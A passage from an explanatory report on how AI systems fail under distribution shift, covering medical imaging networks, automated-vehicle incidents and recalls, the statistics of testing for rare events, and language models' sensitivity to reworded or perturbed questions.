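| 0.1% | 9.9% | 84.9% | 68.3% |

When the training hospitals had equal rates of pneumonia, the network did about as well in Indiana as it did at those hospitals. As the rates moved apart, its score rose at the training hospitals and fell in Indiana. The rise is well established, but the fall is less certain because the Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia and the margins of error overlap.

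The first table also shows that combining data from two hospitals doesn't necessarily make a network worse at other hospitals. The network trained on both had the highest score in Indiana, though again with a wide margin of error. The danger is that a buyer would see 93.1% and expect the same performance at their own hospital. The two hospitals' labels also differed, because the labelling program for Mount Sinai counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

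Testing at another hospital does not catch every shortcut. Zech and colleagues describe a network meant to detect a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest tube. If the network learns to detect the tube instead, it may do well at any hospital that treats patients this way, but fail in an emergency department where patients do not have tubes yet.

### Rejected photographs in Thai clinics

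Some deployed networks fail by giving no answer rather than a wrong one. Google developed a network that screens retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, and patients could wait up to ten weeks for a result. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that used the system.

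The system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Its developers had trained it on high-quality photographs and designed it to refuse poor ones. Nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and some images came out blurred or partly dark. A more robust network might have accepted more of the dark photographs. Slow internet connections also caused delays, which a more robust network would not have prevented. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload. One nurse said that the clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

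A wrong answer can send a patient home with an untreated disease without anyone noticing, whereas a refusal is visible, so someone can act on it. At first, patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Some had to miss work or had no car, and the nurses thought some of the visits were unnecessary. The researchers then had specialists review the rejected images and the patient's records first (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

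The system was accurate when it did give an answer. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) tested it on 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites. In judging whether patients had sight-threatening retinopathy, it was right 94.7% of the time, compared with 93.5% for local retina specialists. It detected 91.4% of the cases and the specialists detected 84.8%, with nearly the same rate of false alarms.

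Combining the two studies' rates gives a rough comparison of refusals and errors. If the system rejects 200 of 1,000 images and misclassifies 5.3% of the rest, it makes about 42 errors. This is approximate because one rate is for images and the other for patients. A refusal mostly means delay and extra travel, while a patient whose disease is missed can lose their sight. The developers could lower the quality threshold to reduce refusals, but the extra photographs accepted would be the ones the network is most likely to get wrong.

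### Thresholds in breast cancer screening

A different scanner can change a network's scores without affecting its ability to tell sick patients from healthy ones. Breast screening networks score each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays), and the clinic recalls her for more tests if the score exceeds a threshold. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a regional programme in the United Kingdom that began with the vendor's threshold, at which the system would have recalled 48.3% of women. Adjusting the threshold to local data reduced this to 13.0%, but the rate then roughly tripled after a software upgrade on the mammography equipment.

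A general rise in scores could have this effect. If the scores follow a bell curve and 13% of women are above the threshold, raising every score by 0.85 standard deviations puts 39% above it. The women's ranking stays the same, so the AUROC does too, and a new threshold would fix the problem completely. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* cites a similar result for tissue slides. When researchers scanned the same slides on different devices, the AUROC stayed largely stable but the models' calibration changed.

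Other failures are harder to correct because the network ranks patients less well, and a new threshold cannot change the ranking. *Cross-Sensor and Cross-Population Generalization of Deep Learning Models for Digital Mammography* tested networks on data from four countries and found that moving to new equipment and patients lowered the AUROC, a measure of this ranking, by 20 to 30 percentage points. At a threshold that cleared 95% of healthy women, the share of cancers detected fell by 20 to 36 points.

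A network's performance can also drop within a single hospital. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) trained a network to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Its AUROC was 76% on test images from the original collection and 67% on a second collection from the same institution that ended almost a year later.

Google's mammography system maintained its performance across sites in a large British study. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested it at several National Health Service screening services in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. Xi and Golden (2026) report in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* that, on past mammograms from 115,973 women at five services, the system detected more cancers than the first human reader without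 a significant loss in specificity. The researchers had set a separate threshold for each service.

The researchers then ran the system at 12 sites on 9,266 new cases, without letting it affect anyone's care. The new images differed from the older training images, so they monitored the recall rates and adjusted the thresholds. The study supports using such a system at several hospitals with continued recalibration, but not without it. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* notes that most earlier evaluations covered a single site and a single device, so they could not have detected such differences.

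### Rare diseases

A change of hospital can cause many more errors than a rare disease because it affects almost every image. At the fourth hospital in Camelyon17-WILDS, the error rate was 8.3 percentage points higher than at the training hospitals, or 83 extra errors per 1,000 squares of tissue. If a rare kind of tumour appears in one square in 1,000, a network that always misses it makes at most one extra error per 1,000. Missing the rare tumour would do more harm overall only if each miss were more than 83 times as harmful as the average extra error from the change of hospital. That is possible if the rare tumour is aggressive and most of the other errors are false alarms that a pathologist quickly corrects.

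Deployment studies provide little evidence about failures on rare diseases, partly because they leave out unusual patients. Raumviboonsuk and colleagues excluded people with other eye diseases that needed a specialist. The British study excluded about 7% of its original 125,000 women. In a companion study, about 8.7% of cases, including women with breast implants, still went to two human readers. Sending unusual cases to people is sensible, but it works only if someone recognises them in advance. This is easy with implants but can be hard with a rare tumour, which may look like a common one.

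Even without exclusions, most trials are too small to show how a network performs on rare diseases. American regulators cleared the first retinal screening system after a trial of 900 patients, and Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* notes that a primary care sample of that size would typically include few with advanced disease. For a condition that affects one patient in 10,000, researchers would need 100,000 patients to expect ten cases. A hospital could notice within days that its recall rate had tripled, but might take years to learn that its network misses a particular rare cancer.

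Koh and colleagues add that a cancer subtype that is rare in one place may be more common in another. A network whose developers had seen only a few cases of the subtype could therefore fail often at a specialist hospital that treats many.

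## Road vehicles: ordinary obstacles and rare emergencies

An automated car has to act within seconds, whereas a hospital can hold back a doubtful scan for a specialist to review. In the United States, much of the public evidence on how automated driving fails comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator that investigates vehicle defects and oversees recalls. For an automated car, a recall usually means a software update. Many of the failures that NHTSA has recently pursued involved common conditions and obstacles, such as low sun, school buses and roadworks. However, one of the worst failures of a driverless car began with a rare kind of accident.

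### Glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, brakes and accelerates, but a human driver must supervise it and take over when necessary. In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. It also added a degradation detection system, which is meant to warn the driver when the cameras no longer have a clear view.

NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system in October 2024, after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. NHTSA reported that in one of them a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian. In March 2026 it moved the investigation to an engineering analysis, a later stage that can lead to a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal.

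In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the monitor meant to catch failures in the car's perception missed the poor visibility or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. The drivers may therefore not have known that they needed to step in. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those FSD had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

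A network may fail on shifted data for reasons other than the shift. If glare has washed out the part of the picture where a car should be, training cannot help the network see the car, and the weakness lies in relying on cameras. If the car is faintly visible but the network misses it because few of its training images contained glare, distribution shift is the better explanation. NHTSA asks Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust the monitor's training and test data contained. Tesla's answer could help to separate the two explanations for the monitor, but not for the rest of FSD.

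The same letter calls these conditions "relatively common during vehicle operation". It excludes conditions the car can clear itself, such as ordinary rain, which the wipers remove. It also asks what Tesla did to stop the car from braking when it wrongly detected poor visibility, and whether those changes made it miss more real cases. Detectors of unusual images have the same trade-off between false alarms and missed warnings.

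The fatal crash happened in November 2023. Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the monitor the next day. NHTSA notes that, by Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

The count of nine is uncertain because NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting, and it is examining six more incidents. The count also can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because the 3.2 million vehicles are those equipped with FSD, and nobody has published how many miles they drove with it switched on in glare or fog. NHTSA was still collecting answers in August 2026. Its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the questions, including the one about the individual crashes.

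The crashes under investigation happened in ordinary scenarios, whereas one of the public statements that NHTSA asked Tesla to justify is about rare ones. According to that statement, FSD can "react safely to whatever strange scenario you encounter, no matter how rare" because of the fleet's enormous mileage.

### Stopped school buses

American drivers have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has its stop arm out, a routine sight on school days. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo taxi met such a bus in Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car came out of a side street and stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and past the extended stop arm on the other side. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents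 had already happened.

Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles that December. Its account of the cause, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), runs as follows:

1. The car recognises the bus and stops, or starts to stop.
2. Its software predicts what the other vehicles are about to do, and concludes that the car may be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.
3. A feature meant to keep the car from blocking such vehicles overrides the need to stay where it is.
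4. The car drives on while the bus still has its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

The car detected the bus but erred in prediction and in how it ranked two rules. School buses had not changed, and the feature was an old one. The trouble started with a software release of 20 August 2025 that changed how the car predicted the behaviour of others. On this account, the cars failed on familiar inputs because Waymo had changed the program.

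By mid-November, police or school authorities had issued 12 citations for the behaviour, and no collisions had occurred. Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November, but the incidents continued. The Austin school district had counted 24 violations by January 2026, the most recent on 12 January (Ekbatani, 2026, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*).

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends changes, used video to reconstruct that incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). It was a clear, dry morning, and the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It then asked a remote worker in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past the bus, as did five other vehicles during the same stop. The car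 behaved cautiously until a person gave it the wrong answer, which is a warning for any safety plan that passes hard cases to people.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the recall had worked. Most of the reported incidents came after Waymo had completed the fix (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

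The fix was supposed to stop these incidents altogether and did not, but it may still have reduced them, even though most came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and the query came about 51 weeks after that. If incidents had continued at the same weekly rate, about 85% of them would have come after the fix, or nearer 80% allowing for school holidays. A smaller majority would mean that the rate had fallen. The fleet also grew during the year, so the rate per mile could have fallen even if the weekly rate had not.

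### Closed freeway lanes

Roadworks are another ordinary part of driving, and road authorities often plan closures well in advance. In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles after its cars had entered freeway construction zones 13 times. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them, and seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked off a closed lane.

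Waymo says the software in the Bay Area cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The updated software recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority relative to other hazards, and slows the car when it may be inside one. Waymo also improved its advance information about planned closures. A network may have misread unfamiliar arrangements of signs and cones, but the recall report contains no comparison with the training data that would show this.

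The 13 incidents happened on only three days: one on 11 April, five on 19 April and seven on 18 May. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, and a fleet can keep repeating it until someone intervenes. The 13 incidents may therefore reflect only a few separate situations that the software could not handle.

All the driverless vehicles had the new software by 29 June, but the problem returned. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, reports that Waymo issued another recall in November 2026 after its cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times. The company kept its cars off freeways because it had no final fix. California's vehicle regulator had already barred them from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA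 software recalls covering its robotaxis*, Waymo said nobody had reported a collision or injury connected with the closed lanes.

On the same day, Waymo issued a second recall because its cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). A fleet regularly encounters officers directing traffic, even though a single driver rarely does. At two million miles a week, a situation that arises once in a million miles comes up twice a week. Hendrycks and colleagues' example of an officer with an upside-down stop sign may therefore be more likely for a large operator than it seems.

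On faster roads, a Waymo could detect a potentially impassable flooded lane and slow down without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

| Condition | Did the car perceive it? | What else went wrong | Harm reported in the investigation or recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glare, fog or dust (Tesla) | Often not | Late or missing warnings to the driver | Nine crashes, one fatal |
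| School bus, autumn 2025 (Waymo) | Yes | Prediction, and the ranking of two rules | No collisions |
| School bus, 12 January 2026 (Waymo) | It stopped and asked | Wrong answer from a remote worker | No collision |
| Freeway roadworks, spring 2026 (Waymo) | Not in Phoenix, unclear in the Bay Area | Possibly the ranking of hazards | No collision listed |
| Flooded lane (Waymo) | Yes | The car slowed but did not stop | |

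All these conditions are familiar to people, and the cars failed in them for several reasons. More training images of school buses, for example, would not have corrected a rule that made the car get out of the bus's way.

### A pedestrian thrown into the road

A well-documented accident also supports the case for worrying about rare events. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi from Cruise, then owned by General Motors, was crossing an intersection in San Francisco beside a car with a human driver. The other car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the taxi's path. Exponent, an engineering firm, later reconstructed the taxi's actions for Cruise's lawyers.

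1. The taxi braked, but it had almost no time, and it hit the woman at about 19 miles an hour.
2. It ran over her and stopped with her underneath.
3. The software knew that there had been a collision but misjudged where. It had lost accurate track of the woman and classified the crash as an impact on the side of the car.
4. After a side impact, its rule was to pull over and clear the road. It set off again and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching more than 7 miles an hour.
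5. It stopped for good after registering a discrepancy at one of its wheels. The other driver had fled.

The woman survived with severe injuries. The first impact would have been very hard for anyone to avoid. The dragging was easier to avoid, because an attentive human driver would have known that something had happened and would have checked before driving on.

Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, since a car stopped in a traffic lane is dangerous. The rule did terrible harm here because the software applied it to the wrong kind of crash. A rare crash exposed a weakness in how the car handled ordinary ones, as one would expect from Lohn's view of severe failures. The weakness might otherwise have stayed hidden for a long time, because minor collisions do not usually leave a person under the car.

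Cruise recalled all 950 of its driverless cars and changed the software so that they would stay put after such a crash. It estimated that without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving two million miles a week would have one every 5 to 50 weeks on average.

### The curse of rarity

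Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, explain why networks learn so little about events like this from driving data. A network learns from the average effect of its training examples. If only one moment of driving in a million could lead to a crash, almost no batch of training data contains one, and when one does appear, it gives a strong but erratic signal.

The same problem affects testing. Suppose an event has probability p per moment of driving and a tester records n moments. The expected number of events is np, and the typical relative error of the estimated rate is about

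1/√(np)

If p is one in a million, a million moments should contain one event, so the error is as large as the rate. Reducing the error to 10% of the rate takes a hundred events, or a hundred million moments. If the developer then improves the car so that failures become ten times rarer, measuring the new rate to the same relative error takes ten times as much data.

Rarity is a bigger problem when the rare events also vary widely. Two near-crashes can differ in the speed, position and intentions of every road user, and in the weather and road layout. A hundred examples cover very little of that range. As with the combinations of shifts discussed earlier, a scene that occurs only once may consist entirely of common parts.

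### A heavy tail of surprises

Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who works on the safety of automated cars, argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that this variety limits what testing can achieve. Developers often drive a test fleet until something surprising happens, fix the cause and carry on. This works well if a few kinds of surprise account for most of the danger, but badly if the danger comes from an enormous number of different surprises, each very rare.

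The two fleets below meet surprises equally often before any repairs.

| Invented figures | A few kinds of surprise | A heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 10 | 100,000 |
| Miles between occurrences of any one kind | 1 million | 10 billion |
| Miles between surprises of any kind | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Surprises expected in 3 million test miles | 30 | 30 |
| Kinds found and fixed | About 9.5 | About 30 |
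| Miles between surprises afterwards | About 2 million | About 100,030 |

The developers of the second fleet have made three times as many repairs, all of them perfect, but their cars are almost no safer. They would need billions of miles of driving to find most of the remaining surprises.

Developers can tell which situation they are in by checking whether surprises repeat. The standard Good–Turing method divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of surprises to estimate roughly how likely the next surprise is to be of a new kind. In the first fleet, about 1.5 kinds will have appeared exactly once among 30 surprises, so the chance is about 5%. In the second, all 30 are likely to be of different kinds, so the chance is close to 100%.

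Waymo's trouble with school buses and closed lanes looks more like the first fleet's, since the same conditions kept recurring and engineers could work on them, although the first repairs were not enough. The heavy tail is harder to document. Koopman shows what would follow if surprises were distributed this way, but the true distribution has to be measured, and a fleet's early experience provides little evidence about the rarest events. He also assumes that each repair deals with only one surprise. A car that stopped safely whenever it did not understand an event would handle many surprises with one repair, although the Cruise crash shows that even trying to stop somewhere safe can be the wrong response.

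### How many miles would be enough

Even if nobody can list the surprises, a fleet could show that they are jointly rare by driving far enough without a disaster. The required distance follows from a short calculation. Let p be the chance of a death per mile, and suppose deaths occur independently. The probability of driving m miles without one is

(1 − p)ᵐ ≈ e^(−pm)

If a car with death rate p had less than a 5% chance of getting through m miles without a death, then a fleet that does get through them can claim with 95% confidence that its own rate is below p. Setting e^(−pm) equal to 0.05 gives

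m = −ln(0.05)/p ≈ 3/p

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) uses the 2013 death rate for human drivers on American roads, 1.09 per 100 million miles, or p = 1.09/100,000,000 per mile. To rule out a higher rate, the fleet needs to drive about 275 million miles without a death, or 4.74/p, about 435 million miles, if one death occurs. Measuring the rate to within 20% takes (1.96/0.2)²/p, or about 8.8 billion miles. At two million miles a week, the fleet would take about two years and eight months to drive 275 million miles and 85 years to drive 8.8 billion.

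Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025. At the pace NHTSA reported that autumn, they would have reached about 245 million by early December 2026, and the fleet has grown since, so the simplest of these thresholds is now within reach. But the miles have to be free of deaths, and which deaths count is debatable. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. Counting that death tests whether the roads are safer with robotaxis on them, while excluding it tests whether robotaxis cause deaths but requires someone to judge the cause of every crash.

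The calculation also assumes that p stays the same, but developers keep changing the software. Waymo released the version that drove past school buses only weeks after the fleet passed 100 million miles. Nearly all of those miles were driven with earlier versions, so they could not have revealed the new fault.

### Simulating the critical moments

Simulation can produce many dangerous moments without billions of miles of uneventful driving. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained simulated cars to create such moments for the car under test. Their program learned only from the parts of each training drive where another driver's action could lead to a crash. They reported that the method made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

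A simulator full of reckless drivers overstates how often a car would crash on real roads, so the results need correcting. If a sequence of events has probability P on real roads and Q in the simulator, each simulated crash with that sequence counts as P/Q crashes.

Suppose a car crashes only if another car cuts in, which happens in one encounter in 10,000, and then brakes hard, which happens one time in 1,000. On real roads, one encounter in ten million ends in a crash. The simulator makes each action happen half the time, so a quarter of the encounters end in a crash. Each of these crashes has a weight of

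(1/10,000 ÷ 1/2) × (1/1,000 ÷ 1/2) = 4/10,000,000

A quarter of this is one in ten million, the correct rate. To see a hundred crashes, a tester would have to simulate about a billion encounters without the speed-up, but only 400 with it.

The correction works only if the simulator can produce every kind of crash that can happen on real roads. If Q is zero for some crash sequence, no weight can restore it, and the estimate will be too low without any sign of a problem. A simulator of cars that cut in and brake would never have produced a crash in which one vehicle throws a pedestrian under another. Even a simulator that did would have needed a realistic model of what the taxi's sensors detect when someone lies beneath it. The method therefore eases the curse of rarity for dangers that developers have anticipated, but it helps much less with Koopman's tail, which consists largely of unanticipated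 ones.

The estimate also depends on P. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the developers believe, the true crash rate is twice the estimate. The developers can correct that mistake fairly quickly with ordinary driving data, because cut-ins are far more common than crashes.

### Driverless cars and human drivers

Deaths are too rare for a quick comparison between driverless cars and human drivers, but injuries are common enough. Kusano and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks at 56.7 million miles*, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same cities, using data up to January 2025. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, and 85% fewer crashes with a serious injury.

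These differences are large, and they concern the ordinary dangers of city driving. Critics raise several objections to such comparisons. The researchers work for Waymo, although the company publishes much of the underlying data. The human figures include drunk and exhausted drivers and people in old cars without modern safety equipment, so they do not show how Waymo compares with an alert driver in a new car. People also fail to report many minor crashes, and correcting for this requires an estimate. The comparison covers surface streets rather than freeways, where Waymo later had trouble with closed lanes.

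The result provides little evidence about rare disasters. At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, about 0.6 deaths would be expected in 56.7 million miles, so even a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had a better than even chance of causing none. The serious-injury figure is also based on a small number of crashes.

Injury statistics omit illegal passes of school buses unless someone gets hurt. A fleet can therefore have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers and still behave dangerously in one situation. Both findings are useful, because the crash rate measures average harm and the illegal passes reveal a specific fault that engineers can repair.

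### Incident counts and severity

A defect investigation usually needs a pattern. NHTSA could group nine Tesla crashes in poor visibility into one case because glare, fog and dust recur. Nine crashes with unrelated causes would be harder to recognise as a defect, even if they did more harm. Common conditions also reach every part of a fleet within weeks. School buses carry cameras that record the cars passing them. Common conditions therefore feature heavily in incident counts, both because they produce many failures and because those failures are easier to notice and connect.

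A condition's share of the harm can differ from its share of the failures, because the damage a failure does depends heavily on speed and on who is in the way. The fatal Tesla crash happened in a common condition. In January 2026 a Waymo hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, which is also an everyday hazard. According to NHTSA, Waymo reported minor injuries. The Cruise taxi caused severe injuries in an extraordinary situation. These crashes are too few to show whether rare situations do more harm on average.

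Failures that have not yet caused harm are the hardest to judge. Waymo knew of 12 citations for passing school buses during the first recall period and no collisions. If the chance of hitting a child on each such pass were 22%, 12 passes without a collision would still happen about 5% of the time, because 0.78¹² ≈ 0.05. The real chance is surely much lower, but 12 passes are too few to show how much lower. Passing a stopped bus is a common failure, but its worst outcome also requires a child to step into the road at that moment, and the number of citations doesn't show how often that will happen.

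## Language and vision-language models given altered everyday questions

NHTSA could ask Tesla how many examples of glare its training data contained. This kind of question is much harder to answer for large language models, which learn from text on much of the web, and for vision-language models, which also learn from pictures. The companies behind the leading models rarely publish their training data, so outsiders usually cannot tell whether a question is in-distribution. Lin, Bai and colleagues add in *OODBench* (2026) that looking for unseen categories doesn't help either, because a model that learned from the open web has no fixed list of categories.

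Researchers test whether a model's answer stays the same when they reword a question, swap the names in it or add a typing error, since these changes should not matter. If the answer changes, the model may be sensitive to something irrelevant, or its answers may vary even when the question is unchanged. Researchers can distinguish between these explanations only by running the original question repeatedly.

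### Early tests of layout and numbers

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the layout of prompts in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. The largest difference in accuracy they found between layouts was 76 percentage points, for LLaMA-2-13B, a fairly small open model. Typical differences were smaller, but neither larger models nor more worked examples removed the problem. How well a layout worked for one model also did not reliably predict how well it worked for another, so testing models with a single layout can rank them wrongly. Similarly, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on simple shapes depended on which of three prompts it received.

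In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 school arithmetic problems into templates and filled each with 50 different sets of names and numbers. New numbers lowered accuracy more than new names did. Of 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original problems than they typically did on the new versions. One explanation is that some of the original problems had leaked into the training data. Adding a remark that seemed relevant but did not change the correct answer lowered performance by up to 65%.

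Scores also varied between the 50 versions of the test, with a gap between the best and worst version of more than 12 points for one small model and about 15 for another. Chance could produce gaps of this size. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each question right, its scores on sets of 100 questions have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets will be about 18 points apart. The drop in the average score is therefore better evidence of sensitivity to the changes than the gap between versions.

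These models are now two or three years old, and some stronger ones were already much less affected by such changes. GPT-4o lost almost no accuracy on average when the names and numbers in the questions changed. By early 2025, several leading models also solved competition problems with new numbers about as well as the originals. Researchers then began looking for small changes that would still cause errors.

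### Edits that break the method

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) started from 279 of the hardest problems in a popular collection of competition mathematics. Twelve doctoral students wrote a simple and a hard version of each, changing as few words as they could. The original method still solves the simple version but not the hard one. Both versions have different answers from the original, so a model cannot succeed by recalling the old answer.

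In one of the original problems, ten people sit at a round table and three are chosen at random to give presentations. The solver has to find the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats. Of the 120 ways to choose three people, ten are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three speak in a particular order, and the solver has to find the probability that the first sits next to the second and the second next to the third. The three must still be consecutive, but the person in the middle must also speak second, which happens a third of the time, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this right in 10 of 20 attempts, and some of its wrong attempts gave the original answer of 1/12.

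| Model | Original | Old method still works | Old method fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.1% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

MetaMath-13B, a small model specialised in mathematics, seems to have memorised many problems. It solved 32% of the original problems from the collection's public training set but only 5% of those from the test set. Simple edits to the training problems reduced its score on them to 7%.

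All 18 models did worse on the hard versions, where the old method fails, but these versions also require more difficult mathematics, which would lower accuracy even in a model that never misapplied a memorised method. To estimate how much of the loss came from misapplied methods, Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong solutions from each of two models. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to this kind of memorisation. o1-mini failed about a fifth of the hard versions after solving an easier version of the same problem. Applying the 40% share to these failures gives 8% of all the problems, about half the size of its 16.5-point drop. This estimate is rough because, with only 20 solutions, the true share could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%.

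From the text alone, the simple and hard edits look about equally mild. A standard program for measuring similarity in meaning matched nearly every edited problem of either kind to its original. Software that finds similar solved examples would therefore probably find the original problem. Showing a model the original's solution sometimes made it worse at the hard version.

### Typing errors and tone in patients' messages

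Many patients make spelling mistakes or write emotionally, so a system that answers their messages will regularly receive text with these features. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) collected 61 summaries of cancer patients with questions and 147 health questions from Reddit. They altered each in nine ways, including typing errors, extra spaces, capital letters, hesitant or dramatic language, and swapped gender markers. They then asked four models, including GPT-4 and a specialised medical model, whether the patient should manage the problem at home, come in for a visit, or receive something such as a laboratory test.

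Dramatic language had the largest effect, changing the advice about managing at home 12.9% of the time, compared with 7.0% for typing errors. The paper's table gives the average effect, 7% to 9%, as the rate at which advice changed in either direction, although MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* describes it as an increase in suggestions to manage at home. The table lists changes towards less care separately. For the question about managing at home, dramatic language increased these by 6.5 points, while typing errors increased them by only 1.0 point, with a margin of error of 2.6. The changes caused by typing errors may therefore have largely cancelled out, as the gains and losses did when Wani and colleagues shifted pictures sideways.

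The direction of an error matters because telling a seriously ill patient to stay at home is usually worse than offering an unnecessary appointment. Overall accuracy would hide this difference, and could also hide differences between patients. When messages contained extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men.

The tone of a message is hard to change without changing anything else. Llama-3-8B, a small language model, wrote the hesitant and dramatic versions, and the dramatic ones were 10% to 15% longer than the originals. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), a collection for comparing models with clinicians, cautions that changing a message's form can hide or play down clinical information, in which case different advice might be reasonable. MIT News reports that in the researchers' follow-up work, the same kinds of changes did not affect the accuracy of human clinicians,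 which partly answers this objection.

The four models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may do better. However, *Medical large language models are easily distracted* (2025) still found that accuracy fell by up to 17.9% when irrelevant statements were added to questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Some statements mentioned an unrelated person's illness, and others used a medical word in its everyday sense. Letting the models look up information or training them further on medical text did not solve the problem, and sometimes made it worse.

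### Agents with reworded tasks and changed tools

An AI agent can face changes in its tools as well as its instructions. Rabanser and colleagues tested agents under both kinds of change, using 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and working with files, and 26 customer service tasks such as changing airline bookings. They ran each task five times unchanged and also gave the agents five paraphrases of it. In other runs, they renamed fields and changed date formats in the tools, or made the tools fail with 20% probability.

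They measured robustness to each kind of change as

R = min(accuracy with the change / accuracy without it, 1)

An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. The score cannot exceed 1, so chance gains don't offset chance losses, and even an unaffected agent will tend to score slightly below 1.

Most models scored close to 1 when tools changed or failed, but they differed widely in how well they handled paraphrases. The newest models generally improved only modestly. Rabanser and colleagues find this pattern surprising, because a broken tool seems like a bigger problem than a rephrased request. One possible reason is that a broken tool usually returns an error message, which prompts the agent to try something else, whereas a misread request produces no such warning.

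The agents were also inconsistent when nothing changed. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². This is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Four successes out of five give 0.36. Consistency was low for all 15 models, although the researchers had turned off random sampling wherever they could. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because large models know more ways to approach a task. A user who rewords a request and gets a different result may therefore be seeing variation that would have occurred without the rewording.

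Faulty tests can make agents look less reliable than they are. Of the 50 airline tasks in the original customer service test, 24 contained errors such as wrong answers or ambiguous instructions. When the researchers excluded these tasks, the agents' stated confidence matched their results better, because the agents no longer seemed overconfident about right answers that the test had marked wrong.

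### Repeats and variants in Humanity's First Exam

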